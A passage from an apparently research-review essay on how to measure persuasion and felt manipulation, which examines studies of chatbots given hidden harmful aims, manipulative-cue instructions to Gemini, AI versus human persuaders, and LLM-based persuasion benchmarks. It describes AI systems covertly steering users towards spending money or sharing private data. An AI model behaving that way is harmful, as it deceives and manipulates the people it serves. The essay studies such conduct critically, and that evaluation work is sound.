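This is a good reason to ask readers about their own reactions, but it doesn't answer O'Keefe, because it still compares people rather than messages. Baig and colleagues also took both measures at the same final visit, so a smoker who was cutting down for other reasons may well have agreed that the message discouraged her. Their data could help test this, because they randomly gave some participants messages about cigarette litter instead of health. If the ratings were just as closely associated with quitting in the litter group, the association would probably have more to do with the smokers than with the messages.

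*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports two sets of data on fear appeals, from 202 and 204 people. In both, a statistical model in which perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. However, each set was collected at a single point in time, so the model could fit well even if an earlier attitude caused people's answers on both measures.

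Defenders could also argue that O'Keefe's test is too hard. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, report that the effects of different versions of a message typically differ by only roughly 0.2 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.10). With 50 readers per message, a message with that advantage will come out ahead in only about 84 per cent of studies. If the ratings are equally noisy, the ratings and the measured effects will agree on which message is better in about 73 per cent of comparisons, even if the better message's true average rating is always higher.

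If the real difference were half as large, we would expect agreement in only 57 per cent of cases, almost exactly what O'Keefe found. Noise could therefore explain his result, though if it did, the average correlation should be slightly positive, and it is −0.05. Even if the ratings do track persuasiveness in principle, a campaigner who asked 50 readers about each of two such similar messages would still pick the less persuasive one about 31 per cent of the time.

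*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. Messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaigner who can't wait to see who quits smoking can therefore randomly assign people to messages and ask about their attitudes to smoking or their intentions to quit, rather than what they thought of the message.

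### Chatbots with hidden aims

Shen and colleagues gave chatbots secret aims and collected both kinds of answer from the same 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose an everyday question to discuss, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that investing more money, "even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial". Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

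The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions, which varied the chatbot's aim (harmful, prosocial or none) and whether it used information about the participant. Harmful aims included steering people towards spending money or sharing private data. Chatbots without an aim had instructions to give balanced pros and cons. For the chatbots with an aim, the table shows movement towards that aim.

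| Hidden aim | Personalised | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | +10.4 |
| Harmful | No | +9.7 |
| Prosocial | Yes | −0.4 |
| Prosocial | No | −2.8 |
| None | Yes | −0.5 |
| None | No | +3.5 |

Subtracting the change with the matching neutral chatbot leaves an effect of about 11 points for the personalised harmful chatbot and 6 for the non-personalised one. Personalisation made no significant difference. Individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in every condition. Shen and colleagues suggest that prosocial chatbots may have had little effect because many participants already agreed with them.

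The overall comparison between chatbots with and without aims (5.8 against 1.4 points) is harder to interpret. The table's four averages for chatbots with an aim have a mean of about 4.2, and we get close to 5.8 only by reversing the signs of the two prosocial results. The finding about harmful aims doesn't depend on this comparison.

After the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how persuasive and how manipulative the chatbot was. The first version of the paper doesn't give the correlation between either rating and belief change, so we can't tell from it whether, for example, people who felt manipulated changed their beliefs less.

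GPT-4o, as an outside judge, rated the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of participants' belief change, and its judgments of whether a conversation contained manipulation were practically unrelated to belief change.

GPT-4o seemed to do much better when it predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and the starting belief, but its predictions may have depended little on what the chatbot said. The predicted changes correlated at 0.46 with the real ones. Both changes are measured from the same starting belief, and people who start low have more room to rise. If beliefs before and after were equally spread and correlated at 0.6, a program that ignored the conversation and guessed a final belief of 50 for everyone would get a correlation of about 0.45.

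### Warning people during the conversation

A follow-up study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how people regard a chatbot that is changing their beliefs. In it, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw warnings that named the chatbot's tactics and possible motives, starting after its third reply.

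| Average result | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change towards the hidden aim (0–100 scale) | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice seemed biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

People who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim while mostly trusting its intentions. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of this change, because the researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings of belief and confidence. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. But both groups chose their topics in the same way, so regression can't explain the 12-point gap between them. Some people who saw the warnings may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible.

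The group that trusted the chatbot less also changed its beliefs less, but the warnings could have lowered trust and belief change separately. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show whether, within each group, people who trusted the chatbot more changed their beliefs more.

Smith and colleagues come closer to an individual-level test by examining what people in the warned group wrote. Those who replied cooperatively more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Confronting the chatbot about its motives was not reliably correlated with movement towards the aim (−0.08). But under 5 per cent of messages were such confrontations, and someone can feel manipulated without mentioning it.

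### ChatGPT on robots and the working week

A change in overall opinion can also hide changes in the beliefs behind it. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) surveyed 62 master's students in Rome before and after they read an argument by ChatGPT. Half read about whether to encourage the use of robots to care for elderly people, and the other half about whether a four-day week raises productivity. The students in each group pasted the same prompt into ChatGPT but received slightly different texts.

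Many students accepted the benefits that ChatGPT described, but their ethical concerns tended to persist or even grow. Results varied between the two topics. One argument for robots mentioned ethical and emotional concerns only to dismiss them, which may have alerted some readers to problems they hadn't considered. A student's overall answer could stay the same even if she became more hopeful about safety and more worried about loneliness.

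The study is too small to show that ChatGPT is unpersuasive. If opinions varied as much as in the hidden-incentive study, the margin of error with 31 people per topic would be about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Raffini and colleagues describe no control group, so the growing concerns could also have come from answering questions about ethics twice. They call their work a preliminary contribution.

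### Four combinations of feeling and belief

Even a study that measured everything well would find readers in all four cells of this table.

| | Belief changes | Belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reader feels manipulated | The argument works although the reader resents it | The reader spots a trick, or mistakes a fair warning for one |
| Reader doesn't feel manipulated | The argument gives good reasons, or it influences the reader unnoticed | The argument is fair but weak, or a hidden tactic fails |

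The parent who resented the water inspector for mentioning his baby may still come to believe that the tap water contains lead. If he instead dismisses her warning as a tactic, he gives the same two answers as someone who has seen through a fraud, but his belief about the water is false.

Results are hardest to interpret when readers change their beliefs without feeling manipulated, because their ratings can't reflect manipulation they didn't notice. Most people in Smith and colleagues' unwarned group might have given much the same answers about an honest adviser who had convinced them with good evidence.

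One way to separate the two is to check whether people's beliefs have become more accurate. Suppose researchers write a careful argument and a scare story for each of several claims, some true and some false. If the careful arguments raise belief in the true claims by 10 points and in the false ones by 2, while the scare stories raise both by 10, the scare stories don't help readers tell true from false. But more accurate beliefs don't prove that the influence was honest, since on the indifference view even a true claim can be manipulative. The check also doesn't work for questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether polygamy should be legal.

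Researchers can also reveal the argument's hidden aim in a debriefing and then ask about the belief again. Suppose Ben, who moved from 30 to 42, learns that a company selling water filters paid for the argument. If he falls back to 31, most of the change depended on his not knowing this. If he stays at 42, he may have found good reasons in the argument, or he may be holding on to the belief after losing his grounds for it.

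Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's aim and then had people rate its advice again. Both groups rated it lower than before, and the people who had seen no warnings lowered their ratings more on three of the five questions. But participants had given their final belief rating before the debriefing, so we don't know how much of the 15-point change remained afterward.

A debriefing can also undo good influence. Ben might discard an accurate fact about his tap water just because a filter company supplied it. To check for this, researchers could reveal the sponsor of an adviser who gave only sound reasons. If beliefs fell as far as they did with a manipulative adviser, the debriefing would be measuring distrust of sponsors rather than manipulation. Warnings during a conversation need the same check, and Smith and colleagues didn't test them in conversations with an honest chatbot.

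Researchers can also test a suspected tactic by removing it. Half of the readers could see the bottled-water argument with the words "even cancer" and half without them. If both halves changed their beliefs equally, the words made no difference on average, however manipulative they seemed. Because versions of a message usually differ only slightly in their effects, such a test would need hundreds of readers for each tactic.

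## Judging how persuasive AI-written arguments are

Language models can write arguments much faster than researchers can recruit people to test them. Many researchers therefore use quicker methods, such as counting manipulative phrases or having another model rate the arguments. Experiments that measured people's beliefs help us judge these shortcuts better.

### AI against human persuaders

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several studies have found that AI-generated content influences beliefs at least as effectively as non-experts do, and that AI can match experts at writing a single text. In one study, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after interactions with AI and by 9 after interactions with other people.

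The newest results come from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
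|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to study the issues in advance. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

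AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They conclude that AI persuades people by supplying more information quickly. This is plausible, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Coaching led debaters to make 54 per cent more checkable claims but didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which may be too few to matter.

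The gap between AI-written and human-written arguments is smaller for single messages. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes three surveys by the sociologist Robb Willer and his team, in which AI-written and human-written messages about policies such as gun control were about equally persuasive. Both kinds had small effects, and the AI-written messages most affected people who already supported the policy.

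### Tone, reasoning and labels

Readers in Willer's study didn't know who had written the messages, but they attributed the persuasiveness of the human messages to narrative and personal experience, and that of the AI messages to logical reasoning and clearly presented facts. These descriptions show what readers noticed, which may not be what persuaded them. A reader who was won over by the tone might credit the facts because that sounds more respectable.

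Messages that sound logical may contain poor reasoning. In the debates that Robinson and colleagues studied, readers ranked all nine AI debaters as more persuasive than all thirteen humans, who were computer science undergraduates rather than expert debaters. The AI debaters did much worse when a program decided the winners by formal rules of argument. However, under those rules a debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own, so a model could lose by politely giving way rather than by reasoning badly.

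AI can write emotional messages too. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised climate stories on American parents. It found that they can increase empathic engagement, but found no consistent evidence that they change behaviour. The researchers didn't directly measure trust or discomfort, so we don't know whether suspicion weakened the stories' effect.

Telling people that AI wrote a message can change how they respond to it. Walsh also describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which everyone read the same argument against their own position. Some were told that people had written it and others that AI had. Those told it was AI-written were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. They tended to see AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

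Readers can be open to an argument without finding it convincing. Ben may be willing to read an AI's case for keeping plastic bottles and still decide that it is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus that, according to its title, found that labelling messages as AI-generated "does not reduce their persuasive effects". If labels make readers more open to AI-written arguments without making those arguments less persuasive, they do little to protect readers.

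Walsh reports no ratings of felt manipulation, so we can only guess how an AI label would affect them. If readers think AI has no wish to persuade them, a label should make them feel less manipulated, even if a company instructed the AI to sell them water filters. But a label might make readers of a moving story feel more manipulated. Someone who reads "I lost my father to cancer" and then learns that a machine wrote it has good reason to feel tricked.

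A warning can give readers more information than a label does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. In one of the experiments, another group also learned the model's specific motives. Comparing these two groups helps separate the effect of general caution from the effect of knowing those motives.

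### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often a chatbot tries to manipulate people separately from how often it changes their minds. They worked at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

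- people who read cards with one-sided arguments;
- people who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation;
- people who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.

Another language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, and making people doubt the information around them. The last two columns below come from the paper's participant counts.

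| Group | Chatbot responses containing a cue | Initial opponents who switched sides | Participants who signed a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Not applicable | 31% | 34% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 46% | 39% |
| Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 49% | 40% |

The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but didn't significantly change how many people switched sides or signed. Both chatbots did better than the cards. This doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a human, because no human did the persuading in the conversations, and having a conversation may be more engaging than reading cards.

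The instructions did matter in some other experiments, such as those on health, where 55 per cent of people switched to the other supplement after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate them, compared with 41 per cent for the other chatbot and 46 per cent for the cards. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether cues explain the difference. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

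When Akbulut and colleagues then looked at individual cues, they found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning others and sowing doubt correlated with more. They didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these could be due to chance.

A larger problem is that nobody randomly assigned the cues within conversations. A chatbot may appeal to fear when someone resists. In this invented example, it talks to 100 stubborn people and 100 open-minded ones.

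| People | Switched after an appeal to fear | Switched without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Open-minded | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 80 (31%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |

Fear raises the chance of switching by 5 points in both groups, but appears to lower it by 14 points overall because the chatbot mostly frightens stubborn people. Maligning politicians could likewise seem more effective than it is if a chatbot does it mainly when the user has already started to agree.

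Counting cues would be a poor measure of influence even without this problem. A count gives a passing hint the same weight as a vivid threat, and it adds together cues that may push beliefs in opposite directions. It also misses influence that uses none of the eight cues, such as giving someone only the facts that support one side. Counts are still useful for measuring how often a chatbot attempts manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues consider harmful even if it fails.

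The counts are also uncertain, because the model that looked for cues was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on harder ones. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15), though ordinary people agreed with the experts even less (−0.05).

The researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt manipulated. Their closest questions were whether the chatbot gave "a balanced and objective perspective" and whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy experiments, instructing the chatbot to manipulate participants lowered its average rating only from 3.70 to 3.50 out of 5 on the first question and from 3.64 to 3.50 on the second. The chatbot was secretly arguing for one side with or without this instruction, so participants who recognised that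 should have given it low ratings.

### A smaller study with larger effects

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger connection between manipulation and its effects. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI responses that were either neutral or used authority, urgency, popularity or appeals to altruism. The more manipulative the response, the higher people scored for "behavioural vulnerability" (a correlation of 0.71).

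A program calculates the "manipulation coefficient" from the text, and the vulnerability score combines compliance, loss of trust and emotional reaction, so neither is a rating of how manipulated people felt. The paper doesn't state how the vulnerability score weights these three parts.

The score can also rate someone who sees through manipulation as more vulnerable than someone who gives in to it. Suppose that the three parts count equally and run from 0 to 1. Anna rejects the AI's advice, stops trusting it and gets angry, so she scores 0 for compliance and 1 for each of the other parts, an average of 0.67. Ben does what the AI tells him, trusts it completely and stays calm, so he scores 1 for compliance and 0 for each of the other parts, an average of 0.33.

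The paper's figures don't fit together either. It later gives the correlation between manipulation and vulnerability as 0.90 rather than 0.71. It also reports an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41 for the differences between types of response. We can check this from the test statistic, 28.41, and its degrees of freedom, 4 and 476:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) = 0.19.

This is less than half the reported effect. The participants came from academic mailing lists and online communities, so they may also differ from the general public. We would not rely on this study for the size of the effect, and we can't learn from it how manipulated anyone felt.

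### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Researchers sometimes use a model instead of human readers to judge arguments. Verma, Marreddy and Mehler (2026), in *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech*, trained a model on pairs of evidence that people had compared, and it picked the more convincing item in 78 per cent of test pairs. They then used it to judge arguments from American campaign speeches, while another model identified the emotions. Positive emotions were more strongly associated with predicted persuasive strength. This may reflect something about voters, or only that the model gives cheerful wording higher scores.

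Chen and Eger compared such predictions with people's judgments in their 2025 rewriting experiment. Eleven language models judged which of two arguments was more convincing, and the researchers also checked whether making an argument more or less emotional changed the models' rankings in the same way as people's. The F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, and guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33.

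The models looked much better in aggregate. Their rankings stayed the same in about 48 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 54 to 62 per cent for people. But two judges can have identical totals and still disagree about most individual arguments. Suppose a model and a group of readers each judge that emotion makes no difference in 60 per cent of cases, helps in 20 per cent and hurts in 20 per cent. If their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree in only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44 per cent of cases.

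The five readers rarely all gave the same answer, which also limits how well any model could do. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

In their 2026 study of justified emotional appeals, Chen and Eger tested GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even with automatically improved prompts, the models' overall ratings correlated with people's at only 0.31 and 0.35. GPT-5.4-mini did worst at predicting whether people would find an appeal socially acceptable (0.14).

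Individual annotators correlated with one another at about 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the question. The models' results are not directly comparable with these figures, because the models had the easier task of predicting the combined judgement of three people, which is less noisy than one person's. If any two people correlate at 0.34, a typical person would correlate with the average of three others at about 0.45. The models therefore probably did somewhat worse than an ordinary reader would have.

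Even a model that predicted convincingness perfectly might not predict belief change. In the hidden-incentive study, for example, GPT-4o's ratings of persuasiveness were only weakly related to how much people's beliefs changed.

Automated tests of persuasion often also replace the reader's beliefs with a model's, by having one model try to persuade another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, getting a simulated target to hand over money, and rewriting a text to make it more persuasive.

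Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, and correcting for random error raised it to 0.29. The smallest models generally persuaded poorly across the tests. For the five models the researchers accessed through companies' servers, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was zero.

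Refusals explain part of the disagreement. In one test, models had to write misleading evidence for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its attempts, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A model that is very good at misleading people can therefore score low because it usually declines to do so, and its score would understate the risk if someone later found a way around its refusals.

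Some tests also largely measure general ability. In one test, models argued for opinions on social issues, and their ranking correlated at 0.90 with their performance on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks, reporting refusals and general ability separately, and checking results against human judgements.

The comparison of nine tests can't show which one best predicts effects on people, because no people took part. But the tests rank models so differently that they can't all be measuring the same ability. We think language models are useful for screening drafts, for example by discarding off-topic texts, as long as people then judge the remaining arguments.

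### A study design

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI-written arguments are more persuasive than human-written ones, and whether readers' ratings reveal the difference. They could start with 40 factual claims about health and the environment, half true and half false. For each claim, a language model and a human writer each write an argument in its favour, using the same fact sheet and at most 150 words. A different human writes for each claim. This produces 80 arguments in matched pairs.

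Matching arguments on length and facts rules out that AI arguments are more persuasive only because they are longer or use different facts. Using 40 human writers keeps the comparison from depending on one unusually good or bad writer. But if AI's advantage comes from supplying more information, matching removes it. The researchers could measure that advantage by adding AI arguments with no limit on length or facts.

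Next, 1,600 readers each see two human-written and two AI-written arguments, all about different claims and in random order. They also answer the belief questions about a fifth claim before and after reading an unrelated text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used a similar design with 7,996 readers. For each claim, the people who read the unrelated text form a control group, which accounts for belief changes that would have happened without an argument. Random assignment keeps the AI-written arguments from systematically going to readers who are easier to persuade.

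Readers don't learn who wrote the arguments. To separate the effect of an authorship label from that of the writing, researchers could run a separate version that randomly labels each text as human or AI, regardless of who wrote it. They would have to tell readers afterwards that some labels were false.

Everyone rates their belief in a fixed statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines whether the timing and wording of the belief question affected the results of earlier experiments in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. Participants in those experiments described their evidence before rating an AI-written summary of their belief. Defending a belief might temporarily strengthen it, so part of the later drop could be a return to its usual level. Asking participants to rate a fixed statement first rules this out.

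Readers rate their belief a second time right after reading the argument, so the other questions can't influence that rating. They then rate, in random order, how convincing the argument was, how manipulated they felt and their emotions, so that one question doesn't always influence the next. Comparing readers' answers about their first argument can show whether asking about manipulation first makes the argument seem less convincing.

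The false claims provide an accuracy check. Here is one possible set of results, with belief changes already adjusted for the control group.

| Average result | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change, true claims | +8 | +10 |
| Belief change, false claims | +3 | +9 |
| Convincingness (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Felt manipulation (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The AI arguments change beliefs more, seem more convincing and make readers feel less manipulated. But the human arguments raise belief in true claims by 5 points more than in false ones, compared with only 1 point for the AI arguments. If the study included only true claims, researchers might conclude that AI gives people better reasons. Experts who don't know who wrote each argument could also mark its fallacies and false statements, to help explain the difference. The researchers would have to tell readers at the end which claims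 were false.

The analysis by reader compares people who read the same argument and started with similar beliefs, to test whether those who felt more manipulated changed their minds less. Because these people read the same argument, a correlation among them can't come only from differences between arguments.

The analysis by argument tests whether the arguments with the best average ratings also change beliefs most. Researchers could take each argument's ratings from half of its readers and its belief change from the other half, so that a reader's mood or prior opinion can't create a correlation by affecting both measures.

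This analysis needs many readers per argument. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for the arguments' true effects and 20 points for individual readers' belief changes. With 40 readers in each half, the reliability of an argument's average belief change is 4² / (4² + 20²/40), or about 0.62. With five readers per argument, as in ContArgA, it would be 0.17.

The study also needs many claims, because AI may write a better argument than a human about water filters and a worse one about sharks. If AI's advantage over humans varies between claims with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error for the average advantage would be about 1.6 points with 40 claims. With four claims and the same number of readings, it would be about 4 points, and recruiting more readers would hardly reduce it.
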